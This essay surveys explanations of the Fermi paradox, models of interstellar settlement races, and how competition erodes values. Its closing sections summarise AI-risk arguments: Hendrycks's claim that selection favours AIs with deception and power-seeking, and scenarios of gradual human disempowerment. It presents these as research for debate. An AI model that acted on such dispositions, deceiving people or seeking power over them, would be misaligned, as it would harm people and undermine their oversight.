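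A civilisation might turn to smaller scales instead of expanding outward, partly because there is a lot of room there. Centauri Dreams quotes the philosopher Clément Vidal's remark that, for humans, "there is more to explore in small scales than in large scales". The observable universe is about 10²⁷ metres across, while the smallest meaningful length in current physics is about 10⁻³⁵ metres. But room at small scales doesn't provide energy, so a civilisation of tiny, efficient computers could still run more of them with the energy of a second star.

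*The transcension hypothesis* tries to explain why every civilisation would move inward by treating the move as a stage of development, like the growth of an embryo. A civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a "developmental failure", and such failures are very rare late in an organism's development. But embryos develop reliably because selection has removed many lineages that did not. The paper suggests that black holes might produce new universes and so allow selection among universes, though nobody has observed this.

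The hypothesis makes predictions that astronomers could test. A civilisation's radio and television signals should always stop at a certain stage. Planets with signs of life should be rarer towards the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where older civilisations would already have left.

In 2006, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that aliens stop exploring because they become absorbed in games and other artificial pleasures, and that humans are starting to do the same. His argument relies on the gap Bostrom described between what people evolved to want and what leaves them descendants. Technology can imitate what people want, such as sweet food, attractive partners and the respect of others, more easily than it can supply the real thing.

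*The intelligence paradox; will ET get the metabolic syndrome?* (2014) proposes that stress leads living things to become more complex and intelligent, and that they then use their intelligence to remove the stress that produced it. Wong and Bartlett speculate that virtual worlds could take up most of humanity's attention and end its growth without anyone deciding to.

Miller argued that this might not last, because some people will resist artificial pleasures due to their genes or upbringing, and they will have more children. Suppose 1% of a population resists and grows by 1% a year, while the rest shrink by 1% a year. If children take after their parents, the resisters become a majority after about 230 years. Miller expected people with strong self-control and a dislike of such entertainment to predominate eventually. Artificial pleasures could stop expansion permanently only if nobody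 were immune to them, or if the people who enjoyed them kept the immune minority from leaving.

Even a civilisation that lived entirely in simulations might want more computers to run them. It could send machines to collect energy from other stars while its members stayed in their simulations.

### Fear of one's own settlers

A government might forbid settlement because the settlers could become a threat. Wright and colleagues argue that no single culture can survive across interstellar distances. If a message takes longer than a lifetime to arrive, people at each end can't resolve disputes, agree on laws or threaten each other effectively. Wiley compares founding a distant colony to the origin of a new species. In 10,000 years the colony might have different values, better weapons and no loyalty to the world that founded it.

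In 1983 Carl Sagan and the astronomer William Newman argued that a cautious civilisation would never build probes that copy themselves, because a copying error might produce a strain that ignored its limits and consumed everything, including its makers. Wiley replies that engineers can make copying extremely reliable. Sending a probe to every star in the galaxy would take about 100 billion copies. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer.

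The comparison with cancer is less reassuring than it looks, since a tumour kills one person and a runaway probe might threaten a whole civilisation. The comparison also covers only accidental changes, but intelligent settlers might change their values after reflection or because their circumstances differ, and checking for copying errors would not prevent that.

Distant settlements might stay united if their inhabitants lived more slowly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) considers how a civilisation could overcome the limits of short lifespans and the speed of light without new physics. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that minds running as software could choose their own speed. If everyone lived a thousand times more slowly, a message that took 1,000 years would seem to take one. But a group that went back to normal speed would have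 1,000 years to develop weapons for every year the others experienced.

A civilisation that cares a great deal about keeping its values has a reason to stay at home. It could compromise by settling only its own planetary system. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, so a government could keep watch over everyone in a system that size.

A ban on expansion would have to work almost perfectly. If the chance that somebody escapes and founds a lasting colony is one in a million each year, the chance that this happens at least once in a million years is 63%. A ban also wouldn't stop aliens from expanding, so a civilisation that expects to have neighbours might prefer settlers who share some of its values to strangers who share none.

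### Why one exception is enough

All these explanations of the silence face the universality objection, which is that they must hold for every intelligent species in the galaxy, however different its biology and society, and must keep holding over time. The astronomer Michael Hart gave the classic version in 1975. Politics or a lack of interest might explain why hypothetical inhabitants of a planet around the star Vega did not visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants might have felt differently a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that.

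Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that something that might be true of one culture is true of all cultures. People can make this mistake even about a single species. Most Europeans before the fifteenth century had no interest in crossing the Atlantic, but small groups crossed it anyway, on two occasions.

Changes over time are enough to undermine a choice not to expand. Small chances add up, as small risks of extinction do, so a society with only a 0.1% chance of taking up settlement in any century would almost certainly do so within a million years. Once it has founded colonies, each can make its own decision, and a later change of mind at home doesn't undo the settlement.

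A crisis at home does not necessarily harm the colonies. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention Easter Island, where they think the inhabitants caused a collapse by using up their resources, though ancient DNA published in 2024 suggests that the population did not collapse before Europeans arrived. Wiley answers that the island's troubles never reached the other Polynesian islands. He estimates how many migrants a star system in trouble could send to its neighbours. Fuel limits might allow one ship with 200 people every 20 years, or 50 people for each of four neighbours, which is far too few to overwhelm a planet. A sufficiently harmful idea sent by radio might do more damage than any number of migrants, but that would be a different theory from one about overcrowding.

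The physicist Geoffrey Landis tried to explain in 1998 how expansion could end even if some societies want to continue. In his model, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being the kind that founds more colonies, and about five neighbouring stars to choose from. Expansion often stops when the colonies that want to continue are surrounded by colonies that don't, which would leave large parts of the galaxy empty.

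Landis assumed that colonies last forever and never switch between expanding and not expanding. Wiley reran the model, changing one assumption at a time. In one run, colonies died after 20 steps, which opened gaps that expanding neighbours could pass through. In another, each colony had a 1% chance per step of switching. Settlement filled the whole grid in both runs. If colonies died too quickly, however, the civilisation would disappear before it spread very far.

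Societies that expand end up with most of the space, even if they start as a tiny minority. *Eternity in six hours* (2013) argues that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also travel between galaxies. If so, an explanation of why civilisations stop expanding would also have to cover those in millions of nearby galaxies, not only those in our own.

### How defenders reply

Wright and colleagues set three requirements for any explanation based on limits to growth. It should identify what makes fast-growing civilisations collapse, show why this prevents settlement as well as population growth, and explain why no society ever escapes it. Wong and Bartlett come closest to meeting the first, because their mechanism follows from an equation that might apply to any society of interacting individuals. But they allow that some path past burnout might exist, and if even one does, their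 mechanism alone would not explain why no society escapes.

Sandberg and colleagues accept that civilisations are unlikely to behave alike by choice, so they suggest that one might force the others to. An old civilisation could leave machines throughout a large region to stop anyone from launching self-replicating probes. If we lived inside that region, everywhere we looked would seem equally quiet. This explains uniform behaviour better than every civilisation choosing to stop does, but the old civilisation must have expanded first. Its machines would also have to follow their instructions for billions of years, far from anyone who could correct them.

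Another reply is that expansion never stopped and we can't see it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* separates who expands, living settlers or machines, from how visible they are. A few small probes that use little power would be much harder to detect than a galaxy full of solar collectors. If civilisations usually spread this way, the silence is little evidence of whether they stop. But this explanation requires that the probes stay hard to detect and that no settlers follow them to use the energy of whole stars.

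*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* observes that people mostly consider such hypotheses because they might explain why we see no other civilisations, not because they are plausible on other grounds. This may not need explaining, since it would not be surprising if we were alone in the observable universe.

If we are alone, the universality objection no longer rules out that humanity will stop expanding, because a reason to stop can apply to our species without applying to every species. All humans still live within a few light-seconds of one another, so one government or one widely shared belief could in principle keep everybody at home. That would become much harder after the first self-sufficient settlement around another star.

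## What does a race to settle space select for?

Settlers who keep expanding end up with most of the space, even if nearly everyone else stays home. If several groups expand at once, they compete for the same stars. Over many generations, this competition could favour some kinds of settler over others, much as natural selection does among animals.

### The fastest settlers

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled such a race. A ship lands at an "oasis", such as a star with useful material around it. The colony grows for a while, then launches ships towards oases farther out. Whoever reaches an oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce a claim to a place that no one has reached. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that settlers' descendants mostly keep their habits.

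A colony can spend its resources on living well, on growing or on launching ships. Hanson's main variables are:

- *R*, the resources the colony has after growing for *s* years;
- *F*, the resources it needs to build a launch site, and *C*, those it needs for each ship;
- *A*, the number of ships it has to launch for one to survive the flight;
- *x*, the distance to the next oasis, and *v*, the speed of the ships.

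The colony launches (*R* − *F*)/*C* ships, so the number that survive is

*G* = (*R* − *F*)/(*CA*)

If stopping takes no time, one generation lasts *T* = *s* + *x*/*v* years, and the group advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. A group whose *G* is below 1 dies out. Among the rest, the one with the highest *x*/*T* ends up at the frontier.

Hanson's key result is that *G* equals 1 at the frontier, so on average only one of a colony's ships survives to found another colony. If more survived, the colony could have launched fewer ships sooner, and a group that did so would pull ahead. In the invented example below, a colony starts with enough resources for one ship and doubles them every 10 years. The next oasis is 10 light-years away, ships travel at half the speed of light, and one in 1,000 survives.

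| Strategy | Years before launch | Ships launched | Survivors | Distance after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch too early | 90 | 500 | 0.5 | dies out |
| Launch as soon as one will survive | 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 83,000 light-years |
| Keep half the resources for local use | 110 | 1,000 | 1 | 77,000 light-years |
| Wait and launch twice as many | 110 | 2,000 | 2 | 77,000 light-years |

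The group that waits has the most surviving ships per colony, but the fastest group has already taken the best oases by the time those ships arrive. The group that keeps half its resources falls just as far behind.

Frontier settlers would also invest heavily in tougher ships. Suppose the risk per light-year is constant and one plain ship in a trillion survives the trip. Halving that risk lets one in a million survive, and halving it again lets one in a thousand. On average, a thousand of the toughest ships would therefore yield as many survivors as a trillion plain ones.

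Hanson compares the resulting wave of settlement to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers use whatever supports fast growth and ignore the rest, including most of a star's light, because collecting it takes too long. Anyone left behind hurries after the frontier. Hanson suggests that such a wave could have passed our solar system long ago. If it did, astronomers should find debris, a shortage of the most quickly usable materials nearby, and a wall of activity in the distance, but they haven't found any of these.

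This kind of race would not necessarily favour general intelligence. If technology never changes and oases are much alike, settlers face the same few problems thousands of times, and inherited routines may be enough. A ship would still need a lot of stored knowledge to build an industry from rock. Intelligence would help more where oases differ or obstacles are hard to foresee.

### Behind the frontier

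Most settled space would eventually be far behind the frontier. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) considers two kinds of settlers who might live there: those who have fallen behind but still want to catch up, and those who have given up the race.

Those still trying to catch up find the best oases already taken. They stay longer at each stop, send more ships over shorter distances at lower speeds, and devote more resources to watching rivals, manoeuvring and fighting. They also take wild risks, because a small chance of regaining the lead is worth more to them than steady progress. Hanson thinks neighbouring colonies might cooperate closely to avoid aiming ships at the same oasis and to keep outsiders away.

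This environment probably favours intelligence more than the frontier does, because rivals who signal, bluff and form alliances keep creating new problems.

Settlers who stay put could fill the interior even if they were rare. In the example above, a group that left 1% of each colony's resources behind would launch about seven weeks later in each generation. After a million years, it would be only about 100 light-years behind the leaders, so the frontier selects only weakly against leaving people behind. Those people would have time to develop their oasis and settle empty ones nearby.

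If a developed oasis is easy to defend, the first people to stay there can keep it indefinitely. Hanson concludes that the character of the interior would depend for a long time on whichever habits happened to keep the early settlers in place. These habits could be almost arbitrary, because they would have persisted despite selection at the frontier. They might include a love of learning or no interest in it at all.

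In 1998, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to model it. His 2008 essay describes the interior only in words and defers selection among people who stay put to later work. Hanson also claimed only "at least a 5 percent chance" that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

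### Grabby aliens

In later work, Hanson considers how a universe with many separate expanding civilisations would look. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls these civilisations "grabby". They expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, and stop only when they meet one another. Quiet civilisations don't expand, don't last or don't make visible changes.

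The model has three parameters, which describe when grabby civilisations appear and how fast they spread. In any small region that no one has taken, the chance that one has appeared by time *t* after the Big Bang is

(*t*/*k*)^*n*

Here *n* depends on the number of hard steps between dead matter and a grabby civilisation, *k* sets how common such civilisations are, and *s* is their speed.

Hanson and colleagues estimate *n* from Earth's history. Hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, so the time before life appeared (about 0.4 billion years) and the time Earth has left for complex life (about 1.1 billion) each give a rough estimate of the spacing. Dividing Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years by these gaps suggests about 12 steps and 4 steps, respectively. After considering several corrections, they use 6 as a middle value for *n*, with a plausible range of 3 to 12.

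The estimate of *k* assumes that humanity might soon become grabby and that today is a typical date for such a civilisation to start. Grabby civilisations would usually start earlier if they were much more common, and later if they were much rarer.

Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see none. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, we would see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, we would see it for only about 110 million years. Slow expanders should therefore be visible to many young civilisations, often as patches larger than the full Moon.

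With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they could meet a grabby civilisation after roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In simulations with *n* set to 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the waiting times ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years.

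The model also links humanity's prospects to the number of quiet civilisations. Suppose there are *R* of them for every grabby one (this *R* has nothing to do with a colony's resources). The chance that a quiet civilisation becomes grabby is then about 1 in *R*. With *n* at 6, Hanson and colleagues calculate how large *R* must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in various places:

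| Where and when | *R* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere we could in principle see | 1,000 |
| Ever in our galaxy | 10,000 |
| Active in our galaxy now | 10 million |

The first and last rows apply to quiet civilisations that last a million years, and shorter lifetimes would require even higher ratios. Finding the ruins of another civilisation in our galaxy would suggest that few civilisations ever expand, and that humanity's own chance of expanding might be only about 1 in 10,000. The rest might go extinct first, or they might choose to stay at home.

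### Is plain rarity enough?

As Hanson acknowledged in 1998, nothing astronomers have seen is puzzling if any one star is extremely unlikely to produce an expanding civilisation. That would explain the silence without requiring aliens to share a speed, last forever or change the look of their territory, but it does require them to be very rare. If they can travel between galaxies, even one civilisation per galaxy would be far too many, as SciTechDaily notes.

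Grabby civilisations are also very rare, at about one per million galaxies. The main reason to prefer this model to plain rarity is that it explains why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. But if grabby civilisations are about to take all the empty space, no others can appear there later, so our early date is not surprising.

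How early humans are depends on how long planets stay habitable. If some stay habitable for more than a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues usually find that humans are in the first 1% of all civilisations. If none lasts more than 10 billion years and *n* is 6, humans are in roughly the first 10%, which is only a mild coincidence. Planets around small stars may be poorly suited to life because these stars flare violently and the planets tend to keep one side permanently facing the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems matter less on ocean worlds, and that life might develop in many ways that it didn't on Earth.

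The rarity of civilisations seems the better explanation for why we haven't detected any others, because it assumes less. Humanity's early appearance supports the grabby aliens model only if planets around long-lived stars can produce civilisations, and nobody knows whether they can.

The speed estimate also depends on expansion being easy to see. If machines expand quietly, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests, the model would mainly constrain estimates of how many expanding civilisations there are. Hanson and colleagues also allow that if aliens change the space they occupy only subtly, they could be expanding slowly, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky.

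### A race with only two rounds

Selection at Hanson's frontier needs many generations, and crossing 50,000 light-years in hops of 10 light-years provides 5,000. *Eternity in six hours* argues that a civilisation could skip nearly all of them by launching probes from its own solar system directly to every galaxy within reach, about 116 million at half the speed of light or 4 billion at 99%. Each probe would then build launchers and send more probes to the stars around it. Almost every colony would be at most two launches from home, which leaves little opportunity for a more wasteful type to evolve.

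Hanson's 2008 essay assumes that no ship can reliably travel a million light-years in one trip. Whether that is right could depend on how much dust there is in space. *Eternity in six hours* acknowledges that if space contained ten times as much large-grained dust, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

Even with only two rounds, groups leaving the same solar system could race one another. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers a group that turns a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and the rest into energy to launch them. With perfect conversion, they travel at

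*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Using half the matter for probes gives 87% of the speed of light. Using a tenth gives 99.5%, but only a fifth as many probes. Over a billion light-years, the faster probes would arrive about 150 million years earlier. Using only a hundredth would save another 5 million years. The gains shrink, but a group that only cares about arriving first would still want them, so the speed of light doesn't end the race by itself.

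A practical speed limit might end the competition for speed, because once every group can reach it, burning more resources no longer makes probes faster. Near the speed of light, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, and even thin gas heats it intensely. Sandberg estimates that a metre-wide cube would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light, although a long, thin probe could go faster.

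Reaching the speed ceiling would not use up much of the universe either. To reach the most extreme ceiling Sandberg considers, a group would need 100 million times as much matter as it needs to reach 87% of the speed of light. A sphere holding that much matter would be only 464 times as wide as one holding the smaller amount, because volume grows with the cube of the width.

The ceiling would change what selection favours but might not end it. If all probes are equally fast, a group can still improve its odds by launching more of them, which Sandberg compares to having more lottery tickets. Groups might then waste resources on extra probes instead of speed. Sandberg concludes that settlement need not use up many resources, but that conflict or a badly organised race could.

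### Exact copies and early rules

Selection also requires differences between settlers that pass from one generation to the next. Near-perfect copying, which Wiley thinks engineers could achieve, would keep new differences from appearing, especially if probes did not activate faulty copies. The astrobiologists Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might start to prey on the others and stop the expansion. Wiley replies that predators would struggle to catch prey that is always moving outwards at full speed, because the predators also have to stop to copy themselves.

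But exact copying also preserves initial differences. In the earlier example, even if both groups copied themselves perfectly for a million years, the group that launched everything would still win the frontier over the group that kept half its resources. Copying removes selection only if all the settlers start out alike or agree beforehand not to race.

An agreement might divide up the stars before anyone leaves, so that arriving early gives no right to someone else's share. It would have to be made early enough to be enforced. According to Hanson, while the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send better ships to overtake anyone who breaks away, but once progress slows, a group with a long head start is out of reach. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg similarly argues that now is the time to agree on what should hold for all our descendants, while everyone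 still lives on or just above one planet.

Someone would also have to enforce the agreement far from home. *Eternity in six hours* suggests sending "police probes" to most of the reachable universe before anybody can escape. These would do nothing except stop unauthorised settlement. This only works if the probes get there first, so they would have to win the same race.

### Attack or defence?

If attackers usually won, reaching an oasis first would matter less than being strong enough to take it later. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders would have the advantage between galaxies, though he warns that he isn't a physicist. His analysis covers three weapons and assumes that both sides have reached the limits of known physics. Rob Wiblin explains it in a 2026 video for 80,000 Hours.

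A galaxy's worth of lasers might deliver 10³⁵ watts to a target in the next galaxy, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. The light would arrive without warning. But if the galaxies are 2.5 million light-years apart, the attackers see where a target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. They could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that keeps changing course.

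Fast projectiles can steer towards such a habitat. But if they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, defenders who saw the launch would have about 280,000 years to prepare. The defenders would only need to push each projectile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching it.

Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes Millidge on why having to slow down is such a handicap for invasion ships. They must carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. According to figures in *Eternity in six hours*, landing a 30-gram machine from 80% of the speed of light takes a fusion-powered probe of about 14 tonnes. At the same ratio, a 1,000-tonne warship would need a launch mass of about 450 million tonnes. The exhaust would also reveal the ships for thousands of years as they slowed. Sandberg points out that even if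 an invasion succeeded, the defenders could destroy whatever the invaders had come for.

These arguments apply to a civilisation that has spread out and prepared. Humanity lives on one planet with a predictable orbit, which makes it a very easy target. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, greater mobility and improved tracking currently favour attackers in space. He is writing about military operations today, so he and Millidge could both be right if the advantage shifts to defenders as distances grow and people move away from fixed targets. Even then, a fanatical attacker might accept enormous losses to destroy something it hated.

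Strong defence would let slower settlers keep whatever they had already reached. But it would also make speed more valuable at the frontier, because the first to arrive could keep a galaxy for billions of years. Wiblin concludes that a land grab lasting a few million years would probably decide who holds most of the universe. After that, selection between civilisations would be weak, and the traits the winners had at the end of the race, including their intelligence or lack of it, could last for a very long time.

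## Does competition wear away what intelligent beings value?

If a race for space fixes the winners' traits for billions of years, what the winners care about matters a great deal. They could be highly intelligent and care about nothing that people today would recognise as worthwhile. This could happen through value erosion, in which those who sacrifice something they care about gain power or numbers, until hardly anyone still cares about it.

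Bostrom gave the classic account in the same 2004 essay that describes humanity's evolutionary disequilibrium. He argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, which holds that we can trust evolution to keep producing good things because it has already produced minds, language and rising wealth. Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to expect either a good or a bad outcome, and he describes two ways evolution could go wrong while life keeps getting more complex.

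### Minds that hire out their thinking

The first scenario begins with uploading, scanning a person's brain and running it as software. Uploads can copy themselves, and engineers gradually learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload who needs her accounts done rents a better arithmetic module than her own. Later she rents one for language, and finally one that reads her goals and manages her life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, and Bostrom compares them to people who enjoy knitting their own cardigans. Because they produce less than the uploads who rent modules, they lose out to them over time.

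Eventually the economy might consist entirely of modules and vast networks of them, none conscious. Most people assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its employees feel, and they would close one without regret if it benefited nobody. Bostrom imagines a civilisation made up of such unconscious systems, richer and cleverer than ours, with no conscious being to benefit from it. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, because he thinks a conscious machine would matter as much as a person.

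Whether this could happen depends partly on engineering. If an arithmetic module works well only with a language module built to fit it, and both need a matching planner, the most efficient unit might be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom thinks this is possible but sees no reason to rely on it, because human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The answer also depends on what consciousness requires. A network of rented modules might be conscious in some unfamiliar way, and nobody knows how to test for that.

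### Work without enjoyment

In the second scenario, everyone stays conscious but gives up games, art, friendship and love, because the beings that spread fastest are those that only work. We evolved a taste for these activities when they helped our ancestors, but they may not help our successors. Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents", from the Greek word for flourishing, for agents that keep consciousness and such activities for their own sake.

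People can afford leisure today because the economy has grown faster than the population for a long time. Children take years to raise, but an upload can make an adult copy of itself almost instantly. If the number of uploads doubled every month while the economy doubled every year, income per head would fall to about one two-thousandth of its starting level within a year. In practice, income would stop falling once uploads earned barely enough to pay for the computers they run on. An upload who spent a tenth of her time on music might then earn too little to keep running.

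The scenario is less convincing about how the work would feel. Selection acts on what agents do, and workers who loved making tiny improvements in output would do it at least as well as workers who hated it. If the workers were content, their world would still have lost most of what makes human life interesting, but it would be much better than one in which they were miserable.

Music and play might survive as ways to advertise fitness. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of his tail, so the tail shows peahens that he is fit. Human art and sport may partly serve the same purpose. Bostrom doubts that this would last. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploaded minds don't need. They could also hire auditors to inspect them directly, as lenders today prefer bank statements to expensive watches. And some displays aren't worth keeping, such as the potlatch ceremonies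 where rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth to show that they could bear the loss.

### Richer every year and still losing

Eudaemonic agents could lose to their rivals in two ways. They might run out of resources and die out, as a species does when a competitor takes its food. Or they might survive, perhaps without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

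Suppose they start with 99% of all wealth and it grows by 1% a year, while their rivals' 1% grows by 2% a year. The two groups draw level when

99 × 1.01^*t* = 1.02^*t*

which gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01), or about 466 years. By then, the eudaemonic agents are about 100 times as rich as when they started. The last column of the table shows what would happen if total wealth could not grow and the shares changed in the same way.

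| Years | Eudaemonic share | Their wealth if the total grows | Their wealth if the total is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 93% | 7 | 0.94 |
| 466 | 50% | 103 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 21,000 | 0.005 |

Bostrom considers even a shrinking share a disaster, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. But nobody in the third column is worse off than before, so the only loss is of good things that never happen. People who care mainly about the welfare of those who exist may not find that very alarming.

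Over long periods, though, the case in the third column becomes the case in the fourth. Once growth runs into physical limits, one group can gain only what another loses. A small difference in growth would be enough. If the rivals grew by 1.01% a year instead of 2%, they would catch up after about 46,000 years, which is still very short compared with the lifespan of a typical mammal species.

### Why markets may not protect them

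Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value a eudaemonic life would preserve it just by paying for it. One reason to think they might is that governments today see no need to tax investment to make sure people spend enough on enjoying themselves.

One problem is that property may not be secure. Powerful rivals could seize what eudaemonic agents own, or influence governments to pass laws in the rivals' favour. The eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they are less productive. Even perfect law enforcement wouldn't solve the problem, because it would protect only existing property, and nobody owns the stars yet. In a race like Hanson's, they go to whoever arrives first.

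Preferences may also drift. If 0.1% of eudaemonic agents lost their eudaemonic preferences in each generation and nobody changed in the other direction, half would have lost them after about 700 generations, even if their rivals grew no faster. Even perfectly copied minds would change as they learned, grew or added abilities. Bostrom thinks a society could rule out such changes only by banning experiment altogether, which would itself be a bad outcome. A ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to do it.

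The third problem is free riding. Suppose a million people want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, and a $100 donation would do $1,000 worth of good, shared equally among them. The donor's own share is a tenth of a cent. So each person spends the money on something else, and the eudaemonic agents disappear, although everyone would have preferred to save them.

The argument from drift is the weakest of the three unless something makes the drift one-sided. If the same proportion of each group switched to the other in every generation, the population would settle at half and half. Competition could make the drift one-sided by rewarding one direction of change, but then the problem is again that one group grows faster than the other.

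Bostrom also doubts that open conflict would necessarily wipe out the eudaemonic agents. They would probably not all be on the same side in a war for resources. Some could join the winning alliance, and those agents could be safe forever if its members had technology that let them make permanent commitments. He would prefer to protect eudaemonic agents without a war, by creating a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. All of this assumes that eudaemonic agents are less competitive than their rivals, which would be false if they could copy their rivals' strategies and postpone their enjoyment.

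### The polluted lake

Competition can wear away values even if nobody is replaced. In the 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander describes a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm reduces every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so if they all pollute, they earn nothing. If every farm uses a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700.

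One owner then switches off his filter and earns $999, while the others get $699. Each of the others can gain $299 by doing the same, whatever the rest do, so without an enforced agreement all the owners could end up with nothing, even if they all love clean water. Alexander argues that any competition pressures people to sacrifice whatever doesn't help them win, even when everyone ends up worse off.

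This can happen much faster than evolution. Bostrom similarly argues that if societies expect to lose by continuing worthwhile activities, they may cut back on them long before a rival overtakes them.

Alexander lists four things that have held the process back so far. People sometimes have resources to spare, human bodies need food and sleep, companies and governments have to please customers and voters, and people can coordinate, as the fish farmers could by hiring an inspector. He fears that technology will weaken the first three, which would leave coordination as the main protection.

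### When people stop being useful

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks uses evolutionary reasoning to argue that companies and armies that hand decisions to the most effective AIs will beat those that keep people in charge. AIs will therefore spread if they have traits that help them gain influence, which Hendrycks expects to include deception and seeking power. Animals evolve to help others mainly when the others are relatives or can return the favour, and an AI far more capable than humans would have neither reason to help us.

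*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on this argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that people understand less well is selfish in this sense, even if it does not want to take control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI were selfish. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, workers would receive a much smaller share of income, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. A state funded by taxes on AI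 companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

Culture could change in the same way. Some ideas spread because they help people, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers could do only limited harm, because it ran out of followers or its society lost to others. If AIs could keep such an ideology going, it could do far more harm.

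Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, much as Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while AIs make more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more expressive than ever but have little influence on the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until many people can no longer afford to live.

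On this account, making every AI obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would still be competing. An owner who kept people in jobs that machines did better would lose to one who didn't. But people can keep their income and influence without being economically useful. Pensioners do, although they may be a special case because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario for its account of mechanisms and for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. After the progress of the past two years, assuming that progress will continue seems a smaller weakness than assuming that voters would not act while they still had power.

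### What selection needs

These arguments combine two processes. Alexander's fish farmers respond to incentives, while Bostrom's uploads and Hendrycks's AIs undergo selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, the variation must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that matter.

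A standard formula for breeding shows how much depends on resemblance:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents differ from the average, *h*² is the fraction of that difference their offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation. Suppose the most successful companies score 10 points above average for ruthlessness. If the next generation of companies inherits 80% of the difference, the average rises by 8 points. If only 5% carries over because new managers bring different ideas, the average rises by half a point, and other influences could easily cancel that out.

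AI systems can meet all three conditions. Developers release many different models, users adopt some more than others, and new models often reuse the code, data or methods of successful ones. Uploads would meet the inheritance condition almost perfectly.

Natural selection may not require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by selection even if its members never reproduce. Similarly, in the wealth example above, the fast-growing group takes over without anyone having children.

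### Bred like dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes it selfish. Dogs meet them too, but for thousands of years people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so most breeds are gentle. Wild animals become selfish because nobody chooses which of them reproduce, whereas developers choose which AIs to copy and discard those that deceive or disobey.

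Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small random changes accumulate along separate lines of descent. AI designers make large, deliberate changes and copy ideas from competitors, so lines of descent mix and selection has less effect.

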